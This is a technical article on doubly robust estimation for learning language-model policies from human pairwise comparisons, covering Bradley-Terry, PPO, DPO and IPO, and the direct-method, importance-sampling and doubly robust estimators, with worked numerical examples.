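# Doubly Robust Estimation for Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences

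## Learning from human comparisons as an off-policy problem

Doubly robust estimation is a way to estimate an average when the data come from a different process than the one under study. It combines two fitted models, one that predicts the outcomes and one that describes how the data were generated, and its estimate converges to the true value if either model is correct. Statisticians first developed it for missing data and causal inference. In a drug study, for instance, one model predicts how patients fare and the other predicts which patients got the drug. Researchers now apply the method to language models, using people's comparisons between pairs of responses from one model to estimate how much they would like the responses of another.

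Developers rely on comparisons because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one consistently. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the practice to two groups who independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward that a designer specifies. The two groups instead proposed inferring the goal from qualitative judgments. A 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues became the usual reference for the modern form.

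### The data and the preference function

A language model draws its response to a prompt at random from a probability distribution called a policy. A policy $\pi$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Each record of comparison data has the form $(X, Y_1, Y_2, Z)$, where $X$ is the prompt and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are two responses drawn independently from the data policy $\pi_{\text{data}}$, the model or mixture of models that wrote them. The label $Z$ is 1 if the person comparing the responses preferred $Y_1$ and 0 if they preferred $Y_2$.

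The preference function is the true probability behind the label:

$$g^*(x, y_1, y_2) = P(Z = 1 \mid X = x,\, Y_1 = y_1,\, Y_2 = y_2).$$

The preference probability $g^*$ usually lies strictly between 0 and 1 because people disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define it as an average over the people who might have judged the pair. Swapping the two responses turns $g^*$ into $1 - g^*$. A single label shows which response was preferred, but not how strong the preference was or whether either response was any good.

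### The Bradley-Terry model

Nobody can collect enough labels to estimate $g^*$ separately for every pair of texts, so most methods assume a structure. The usual one is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$g^*(x, y_1, y_2) = \sigma\big(r^*(x, y_1) - r^*(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Here $r^*$ assigns a single number, the reward, to each response to a prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it.

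The model rules out cycles, in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but a consistent order is not enough for it to hold. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly when the log-odds of preference, $\log\big(g^*/(1-g^*)\big)$, sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. The log-odds are 0.85 for each pair, so under the model they must be 1.69 for A over C, a probability of 84%. If people choose A over C only 60% of the time, the model is false even though the order A, B, C is consistent.

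The Bradley-Terry model might be false for ordinary reasons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) mentions that different attributes can dominate different comparisons and that annotators differ from one another. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds that people notice some differences between responses more readily than others. Xing also tested the Bradley-Terry model on votes from the public platform described in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true and only sampling noise produced cycles (p = 0.008). The misfit is statistically clear but small, about 0.0013 bits per comparison after correction for noise.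 The test compared whole language models, pooling votes across many prompts and voters. Pooling can itself create cycles, so the test does not show how far preferences among responses to a single prompt depart from the Bradley-Terry model.

A small average misfit can still matter for particular responses. Xing gives an example with three responses in which people prefer A to B and A to C by the same modest margin, and B to C by a wide one. Suppose these preference rates are 60%, 60% and 88%. The majority preferences support the order A, B, C, but if the three pairs are compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because B's large win over C raises its reward.

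In such cases, the data policy also affects what the fit converges to, even with unlimited labels, because it determines which pairs people see. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit converges to the member of the Bradley-Terry family closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

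### The PPO pipeline

The older way of training on comparisons has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$, a network that scores a single response, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Writing $y_w$ for the response the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other, they minimize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

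They then train the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized. The standard algorithm for the second step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the pipeline is named after it.

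Kaufmann and colleagues list the practical advantages of splitting the work: the reward model is an ordinary supervised learning problem, developers can test it separately, and the policy can keep learning from responses that no person has labeled. The last advantage also carries a risk, because the reward model learned from one policy's responses and now scores another's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for the penalty, which keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and also preserves variety.

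### From the penalized objective to direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in the same paper. Their method removes the separate reward model, and its loss follows from the objective above in a few lines. For a fixed prompt and any reward $r$, define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{C(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

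where $C(x)$ is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the penalized objective turns it into

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log C(x).$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

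Computing $C(x)$ would mean summing over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log C(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $C(x)$ cancels. Write $h_\pi(x, y) = \beta\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the scaled log-ratio of a response. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

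$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(h_\pi(x, y_w) - h_\pi(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

An example with two responses shows the correspondence. Suppose the reference policy gives each response probability 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The optimal policy then gives them probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. In the other direction, the difference between the two scaled log-ratios in the loss is exactly 1, which is the reward gap. Training needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the recorded responses, without sampling from the model or using a separate reward model.

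### Identity preference optimization

Both methods use the Bradley-Terry model, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues showed that this can make the penalty ineffective. If people always prefer $y$ to $y'$, the model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy then gives $y'$ probability zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Small samples often make preferences look this certain. If people prefer $y$ 80% of the time, three labels on the pair will all agree in 52% of cases. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the PPO pipeline avoids the most severe effects in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which therefore underfits.

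Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), drops the reward and maximizes a preference probability directly. The total preference for a target policy $\pi$, the policy that someone wants to evaluate or train, is the probability that people prefer its response to one from the reference policy, averaged over prompts:

$$p^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[g^*(X, y, y')\big].$$

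IPO maximizes total preference minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the original paper the opponent $y'$ comes from the data policy. For training, the objective reduces to a squared loss on the recorded pairs,

$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2},$$

whose target $1/(2\beta)$ is finite, so unanimous labels no longer drive a probability to zero.

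Total preference is defined for any $g^*$, even one with cycles, but its value depends on the opponent. In the earlier example with three responses, A is preferred to B and to C 60% of the time, and B is preferred to C 88% of the time. Against an opponent that gives all three equally often, B wins 59% of the time and A wins 57%. If the opponent gives C only a tenth of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B, A wins 56% of the time and B wins 49%. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that for any fixed opponent distribution, there are preferences for which IPO fails to give the highest probability to a response that beats all others.

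### Why the data are off-policy

Data are on-policy when they come from the policy under study and off-policy when they come from another. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes public preference datasets such as HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF as off-policy, since their responses stay the same whatever model someone is auditing. Training creates the same situation even when the data start out on-policy, because it changes the policy, and the finished model gives responses that people never compared. Off-policy evaluation uses one policy's records to estimate how well another would perform, and *OTROPE* (2026) notes that for language models the records typically lag behind the model being evaluated.

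Suppose responses to a prompt are either brief or detailed, and people prefer a detailed one to a brief one 70% of the time and are indifferent between two of the same kind. The data policy, which is also the reference policy here, writes a detailed response 20% of the time, and the target policy does so 80% of the time. Averaging over the four combinations gives the target policy a total preference of 0.62. However, the plain average of the labels $Z$ is 0.5 for any target policy, because $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ both come from the data policy and are equally likely to win.

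The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average value over repeated samples and the truth, here $0.5 - 0.62 = -0.12$. The estimator's variance measures how much its value scatters from sample to sample, here $0.25/n$ for $n$ records. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the truth and equals the squared bias plus the variance. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the truth as the data grow. With 100 records the mean squared error of the plain average is 0.0169, and with 10,000 it is still 0.0144, nearly all of it squared bias, so more labels of the same kind do not help. A useful estimator has to model the preferences for responses the data policy rarely produced, reweight the records with importance weights, or do both.

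DPO's loss contains no term for the data policy, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts it as an advantage that the method does not rely on how the samples arose. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the policy class is flexible enough and the data policy gives every response some probability, then the best-fitting policy is indeed the same whichever data policy produced the pairs. Chen and colleagues call this invariance fragile because it fails when the Bradley-Terry model does not hold. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise finds that the distribution of the recorded responses shapes the DPO optimum, so DPO and the PPO pipeline may end at very different policies. The effect can also appear in practice. In *CroCo* (2026), a model trained with DPO on another model's responses gained at most 1.7 points over its baseline, less than it gained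 from training on its own responses.

### The data policy and the reference policy

The data policy generated the responses that people compared. Training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference policy, and total preference compares the model with that same policy. Many papers use one symbol for both policies. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does so and assumes that its records come from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use separate symbols, but their proof that IPO has a unique optimum requires both policies to give positive probability to the same responses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) also separates the opponent's distribution from the data and reference policies.

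With the policies kept apart, the optimum of the original IPO objective shows what each one does. In the notation used here, the result that Chen and colleagues state is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\big[g^*(x, y, y')\big]\Big).$$

The exponential factor adjusts the reference policy. The data policy appears inside that factor and determines which opponents count.

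The two coincide when developers sample fresh pairs from the model they are about to train. They differ when a team downloads a public dataset written by another model, which is common because labels are expensive. They also differ when many models wrote the responses. By January 2024, the data in *Chatbot Arena* covered 243,329 conversations and 50 models. No single model describes the source of these responses, and a mixture does so only approximately, because the two responses in a comparison come from different models and are not independent draws. For logs of language-model agents, which act over many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the data policy as unknown and possibly a mixture of configurations.

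Rafailov and colleagues faced the first of these cases in 2023. When the model behind a public dataset was unavailable, they made a reference policy by training on the preferred responses. This is a reasonable starting point for DPO, but it would be a poor estimate of the data policy because preferred responses don't represent all responses. In the example above, 26% of preferred responses are detailed, compared with 20% of all responses. Xu and colleagues propose fitting to both responses in each record, which avoids this selection bias.

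A mismatch also causes problems for measuring total preference. Xu and colleagues use the recorded responses in place of the reference policy's, which works only if the reference policy generated them. Otherwise the records are off-policy for both the target policy and the reference policy it is compared with.

### What can be misspecified

A model is misspecified when its form or inputs prevent it from matching the truth, however much data it gets. Xu and colleagues list three places where this happens in preference learning.

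The first is the preference model, the fitted approximation of $g^*$. Wills and colleagues separate three sources of error in the Bradley-Terry case. More labels reduce the error from finite data, and a larger network reduces the error from limited capacity. Neither removes the error from triangles whose log-odds do not sum to zero, because no assignment of single scores can express them.

The reward model can be wrong even if the Bradley-Terry model is right, for example by rewarding length where people value substance. Xu and colleagues treat DPO as free of this error because it fits no reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a good reason to doubt that. In DPO the policy itself encodes a reward, and a network with finitely many parameters cannot encode every reward. The paper's example has three responses with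 rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter that can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the recorded comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the probability of the first. The second response, which is the best, then becomes less likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

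The third is the data policy, the model that wrote the recorded responses. Xu and colleagues call it the reference policy because the two are the same in their setting. The distinction matters here because an estimate of the data policy can be wrong, whereas the reference policy is chosen by the developer and can be a bad choice but hardly a false one. As *OTROPE* points out, fitting an estimate of the data policy from additional data takes computation and can introduce its own misspecification.

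## Two basic estimators: modeling the preference and reweighting the data

The direct method estimates total preference by using a fitted preference model to predict how people would judge comparisons that aren't in the data. Importance sampling instead reweights the recorded human judgments so that the responses match the distribution the target policy would produce.

A small example shows how each can fail. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The data policy, which is also the reference policy, gives A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. The target policy gives A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.75. People prefer B to A with probability 0.8, and a comparison of two identical responses counts as 0.5. Drawing one response from each policy gives four combinations:

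| Target policy's response | Reference policy's response | Probability of the pair | True preference for the target's response | Prediction of a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | B | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | A | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | B | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weighting the true preferences by the pair probabilities gives the total preference:

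$$0.1875(0.5) + 0.0625(0.2) + 0.5625(0.8) + 0.1875(0.5) = 0.65.$$

### The direct method

For each recorded prompt, the direct method draws responses from the target policy, predicts the probability that each would beat the two recorded responses, and averages the predictions. With $n$ comparisons and a fitted preference model $\hat g$, the estimate is

$$\hat p_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid X_i)}\big[\hat g(X_i, y, Y_{i,a})\big].$$

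The recorded responses $Y_{i,1}$ and $Y_{i,2}$ can serve as opponents because the reference policy generated them. The labels $Z_i$ do not appear in the formula, so they affect the estimate only if the analyst used them to fit $\hat g$. Xu and colleagues allow $\hat g$ to be an existing preference model, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the data, or something more general.

Suppose $\hat g$ puts the probability that people prefer B to A at 0.6 instead of 0.8, as in the last column of the table. The direct method then returns

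$$0.1875(0.5) + 0.0625(0.4) + 0.5625(0.6) + 0.1875(0.5) = 0.55.$$

Its bias is the average of $\hat g - g^*$ over pairs of target and reference responses, here $0.5625(-0.2) + 0.0625(0.2) = -0.1$.

The direct method needs a preference model that is accurate on the responses the target policy favors, but the model is fitted mostly to responses the data policy favored. It can therefore be accurate on average over the records and still be poor where the target policy puts most of its probability. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, identify this mismatch as a weakness of the direct method. *Beyond IPS* (2026), on advertising systems, adds that the bias may differ between candidate policies, in which case the direct method can pick the wrong one. A bias shared by all the candidates would not change their ranking.

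The method's strength is low variance. For a fixed $\hat g$, the estimate varies only with the prompts and opponents in the records. In the example, the variance is about $0.008/n$ with the correct $\hat g$. Fitting $\hat g$ increases the variance, to about $0.115/n$ if the analyst estimates the 0.8 from the same comparisons, as the share of A–B pairs that B won. Low variance doesn't help when the model is wrong, because the estimates then cluster around the wrong number.

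### Scoring new responses with a reward model

The PPO pipeline also uses a direct method, since it trains the policy to maximize the average of $\hat r(x, y)$ over new responses from the policy. This average is an estimate of expected reward, and any error of $\hat r$ on those responses enters the estimate directly. Substituting $\hat g(x, y, y') = \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y) - \hat r(x, y')\big)$ into the formula for $\hat p_{\text{DM}}$ gives an estimate of total preference from the same reward model.

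In the example, a preference probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39 between B and A, and a probability of 0.6 to a gap of 0.41. Moving from the data policy to the target policy shifts half of the probability from A to B, so the true gain in expected reward is 0.69, while the wrong reward model gives 0.20.

Expected reward and total preference can rank policies differently even when the reward model is perfect. Suppose every reference response has reward 0. A policy whose responses all have reward 1 wins 73% of comparisons. If another policy's responses have reward 4 half the time and −1 otherwise, its average reward is higher, at 1.5, but it wins only 63%. The logistic function flattens out at large reward gaps, so a response far better than the reference adds little more to total preference than a clearly better one.

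In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyze how the reward model's errors change during policy training. A misspecified model's best fit depends on which pairs people compared, so it changes once training has moved the policy. The fitted reward model is then an inconsistent estimate of the best fit under the new policy, and the gradient that updates the policy is generally inconsistent too. If some setting of the reward model matched the true reward exactly, it would remain the best fit as the policy moved. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no such setting exists, which seems reasonable for a network that imitates human judgment.

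They correct for this by refitting the reward model on the old comparisons, reweighted toward pairs that the current policy would produce. They tested the method on a summarization task, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. A one-billion-parameter model beat the dataset's reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO training and 73.6% after three rounds of the corrected method, averaged over three runs.

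It is less clear how much of this gain came from the reweighting, because the corrected method also moves the penalty's reference policy forward after each round. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to control their variance, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. Their analysis of the bias is convincing, but the language-model experiments used only a very weak form of the reweighting needed to correct it.

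### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs no preference model. It uses the importance weight

$$w(x, y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is above 1 for responses that the target policy gives more often than the data policy did. Xu and colleagues base their estimator on the identity

$$p^*(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(X, Y_1)\,Z + w(X, Y_2)\,(1 - Z)\big].$$

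The proof begins with the first term. For a given prompt and pair of responses, the average of $Z$ is $g^*(X, Y_1, Y_2)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(X, Y_1)\,Z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[w(X, Y_1)\,g^*(X, Y_1, Y_2)\big].$$

The next step is a change of measure, which means rewriting an average over one distribution as an average over another. Fix the prompt $x$ and the second response $y_2$. Averaging over $Y_1$ gives

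$$\sum_{y} \pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\,g^*(x, y, y_2) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,g^*(x, y, y_2).$$

The data policy's probabilities cancel, which leaves an average over responses from the target policy. The opponent $Y_2$ still comes from the data policy, which is also the reference policy, so averaging over $Y_2$ and the prompt gives exactly $p^*(\pi)$.

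The second term follows by symmetry. The variable $1 - Z$ is the label for the same comparison with the responses swapped, and its average is $1 - g^*(X, Y_1, Y_2) = g^*(X, Y_2, Y_1)$. The same change of measure, applied to $Y_2$, shows that $\mathbb{E}[w(X, Y_2)(1 - Z)]$ also equals $p^*(\pi)$. Averaging the two results gives the identity.

The cancellation requires coverage, meaning that the data policy must give positive probability to every response that the target policy may give. If a model other than the reference policy generated the opponents, each opponent would also need a weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$, and each label would be multiplied by both weights.

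Replacing the expectation with an average over the records gives the estimator

$$\hat p_{\text{IS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\big[\hat w(X_i, Y_{i,1})\,Z_i + \hat w(X_i, Y_{i,2})\,(1 - Z_i)\big],$$

where $\hat w$ uses the data policy if the analyst knows it and an estimate otherwise. Only one of the two terms in the brackets is ever nonzero, so each comparison contributes half the weight of the response that won.

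In the example, the true weights are $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$ for A and $0.75/0.25 = 3$ for B. A comparison therefore contributes 1/6 if A wins and 3/2 if B wins. The last column below shows the contributions when the analyst wrongly believes that the data policy gives A and B equally often, which makes the weights 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B.

| Recorded pair | Winner | Probability | Contribution, true weights | Contribution, wrong weights |
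|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | A | 0.75² = 0.5625 | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| A and B | A | 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.075 | 1/6 | 0.25 |
| A and B | B | 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.300 | 3/2 | 0.75 |
| B and B | B | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 3/2 | 0.75 |

A wins with total probability 0.6375 and B with 0.3625. With the true weights the estimator averages

$$0.6375 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 0.3625 \times \tfrac{3}{2} = 0.65,$$

which is correct. With the wrong ones it averages

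$$0.6375 \times 0.25 + 0.3625 \times 0.75 = 0.431.$$

The second estimate of the total preference is below 0.5, which would mean that people like the target policy less than the reference policy, so using the wrong data policy has reversed the conclusion. The direct method's estimate of 0.55 was also too low, but it still correctly favored the target policy.

Dudík and colleagues give a bias formula for numerical outcomes that helps explain the size of this error. For comparisons, let $q(x, y)$ be the probability that people prefer response $y$ to one from the reference policy. The bias of importance sampling is then

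$$\mathbb{E}_{X,\; y \sim \pi}\left[q(X, y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid X)}{\hat\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid X)} - 1\right)\right].$$

The relative error in the data policy multiplies the whole preference probability, not just a prediction error. In the example, $q$ is 0.425 for A and 0.725 for B. The wrong data policy overweights A by 50% and underweights B by 50%, and the target policy mostly gives B. The bias is $0.25(0.425)(0.5) + 0.75(0.725)(-0.5) = -0.219$.

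### What drives the variance of importance sampling

With the true weights, the variance of a single contribution is its average square minus the square of its average:

$$0.6375 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 + 0.3625 \times \left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^2 - 0.65^2 \approx 0.411.$$

The estimate from $n$ comparisons has variance $0.411/n$, so with 1,000 comparisons its standard deviation is about 0.02. Using each comparison in both directions reduces the variance by about two thirds. The first term alone, $w(X, Y_1)Z$, would also average 0.65, but its variance for a single comparison is 1.244.

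Disagreement among people accounts for only 0.107 of the 0.411. The other 0.304 comes from which responses happen to be in the records, since an extra B–B pair raises the estimate and an extra A–A pair lowers it. A preference model can predict most of this second part, which is one reason to combine the two methods.

Large weights greatly increase the variance. If the data policy and the reference policy both produced B only 5% of the time, B's weight would be 15 and the variance about 3.93 per comparison, nearly ten times as large. The weight is large because it is calculated by dividing by a small probability, and for long responses the weights can become extreme. Zhu (2026), in *From Weighting to Modeling*, avoids the division by fitting a smooth curve to the relation between outcomes and the data policy's probabilities. But the resulting estimate sums over every possible action, so it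 can't be applied directly to text.

Which basic estimator is more accurate depends on how wrong the preference model is and how many comparisons there are. In the example, the direct method with the wrong model has a mean squared error of about 0.01 at any sample size, nearly all of which is squared bias. Importance sampling with the true weights has a mean squared error of $0.411/n$, so it becomes more accurate than the direct method at about 41 comparisons.

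Experiments have favored the direct method in some settings and importance sampling in others. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, compared the two on 1,000 simulated records with numerical outcomes, giving importance sampling the true data policy. The root mean squared error was 0.099 for importance sampling and 0.056 for the direct method with a correct outcome model. When the model left out an important interaction, the direct method had a bias of −0.072, but its root mean squared error of 0.093 was still slightly below that of importance sampling. With more records, the misspecified model's error leveled off while importance sampling kept improving. Dudík and colleagues found the direct method clearly worse on nine public classification datasets, where a linear model predicted the outcomes badly and the data policy was again known exactly.

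### Self-normalized weights

With the true data policy, importance weights average 1 over all possible records, but in a finite sample their average may be higher or lower. Self-normalized importance sampling divides by the total weight that the sample actually contains:

$$\hat p_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i \big[\hat w(X_i, Y_{i,1})\,Z_i + \hat w(X_i, Y_{i,2})\,(1 - Z_i)\big]}{\sum_i \big[\hat w(X_i, Y_{i,1}) + \hat w(X_i, Y_{i,2})\big]}.$$

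If the records contain too many B responses, the numerator and the denominator both rise and much of the error cancels. In the example, the large-sample variance falls from $0.411/n$ to about $0.129/n$. The estimator has a small bias in finite samples, but Swaminathan and Joachims prove in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that it is consistent for single-response data. They also show that it stays within the range of the outcomes, unlike plain importance sampling. If the data were a single comparison that B wins, the plain estimate would be 1.5, which is impossible for a probability.

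This matters even more when a training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimate. Swaminathan and Joachims show that the algorithm can raise the estimate by exploiting the weights instead of finding better responses. Suppose each prompt appears once in the data and the data policy gave each winning response a probability of 0.01. A policy that memorized the winners would get a weight of 100 on each and an estimated total preference of 50. Self-normalizing caps the estimate at 1, but the policy has still only memorized the data.

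Self-normalizing does not correct the error from using a wrong data policy. In the example, the weights computed with the mistaken equal probabilities average 0.75, and dividing 0.431 by that average gives 0.575. This is the correct total preference for a policy that gives A and B equally often, not for the target policy.

Analysts can check the weights before trusting an estimate. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020), which reports that self-normalizing worked better in practice than clipping large weights, recommends computing the effective sample size,

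$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

and rejecting the estimate if this is less than 1% of the actual sample size. It prefers this check to the older one of seeing whether the weights average close to 1. In the example the effective sample size is 43% of the actual one with the true data policy and 75% with the wrong one, because the wrong weights are more even. The effective sample size warns of high variance but can look reassuring when the weights are wrong, whereas the average weight of 0.75 would give the mistake away.

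## The doubly robust estimator for pairwise preferences

The doubly robust estimator combines the direct method, which fails when the preference model is wrong, with importance sampling, which fails when the data policy is wrong. It starts from the direct method's prediction and uses the reweighted labels only to correct errors in that prediction.

### From missing outcomes to logged decisions

Doubly robust estimation comes from studies with missing outcomes. Suppose researchers want the average result for all patients in a trial, but they have final results for only some of them. They do know every patient's age and health, so they can fit a regression that predicts results from these and average its predictions over all the patients. This requires a correct model of the results. They can also weight each observed result by one over the probability of observing it, so that a patient from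 a group that usually drops out counts as several patients. This requires a correct model of who drops out.

Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, developed a class of weighted estimators for such data and showed that the best of them has the smallest large-sample variance possible under their assumptions. Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, recount how this line of work added an outcome regression to the weighting. In 1999 Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins showed that the combination stays consistent if either model is correct. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, trace the formula back to a 1976 paper by Cassel and colleagues.

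Bang and Robins tested double robustness in 1,000 simulated studies of 500 subjects each, where the true average outcome was 1. A wrong outcome regression used alone had a bias of −0.36, and weighting with a wrong missingness model had a bias of −0.31. The doubly robust estimator's bias was −0.02 when only the regression was wrong and 0.00 when only the missingness model was wrong. Bang and Robins recommend the method for routine use because analysts of observational data can never be sure that either model is right, and the method gives them two chances instead of one to specify a model correctly.

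Dudík and colleagues brought the method to contextual bandits, where a system receives a context, chooses one action and observes only that action's reward. For example, when a website shows a visitor one advertisement, we can't observe whether the visitor would have clicked on another. The rewards of the actions not taken are the missing data, and the old policy's probability of choosing an action replaces the probability of observing an outcome. Rawat points out that this probability is mathematically the same as the treatment propensity in medical statistics, but that this equivalence does not supply the assumptions needed for a causal conclusion.

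For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the response. If each record holds one response $Y_i$ with a numerical reward $R_i$, and $\hat r$ is a fitted reward model, the doubly robust estimate of the target policy's average reward is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid X_i)}\big[\hat r(X_i,y)\big] + \hat w(X_i,Y_i)\big[R_i - \hat r(X_i,Y_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

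The expectation is the direct method's prediction. The residual $R_i - \hat r(X_i, Y_i)$ is the part of the observed reward that the model did not predict. The importance weight $\hat w$ adjusts the residuals so that they reflect the model's errors on the target policy's responses instead of the data policy's.

Dudík and colleagues also calculated the bias when both models are imperfect. In the notation used here it is

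$$\mathbb{E}_{X,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\big(\hat r(X,y)-r^*(X,y)\big)\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid X)}{\hat\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid X)}\right)\right],$$

where $r^*$ is the true average reward. The bias is an average product of two errors, so it vanishes if either error is zero everywhere. It can also be small when neither is zero. If every predicted reward is 0.1 too high and the ratio of the true to the estimated data-policy probability is always 0.8, the direct method has a bias of 0.1 and the doubly robust estimator a bias of 0.02.

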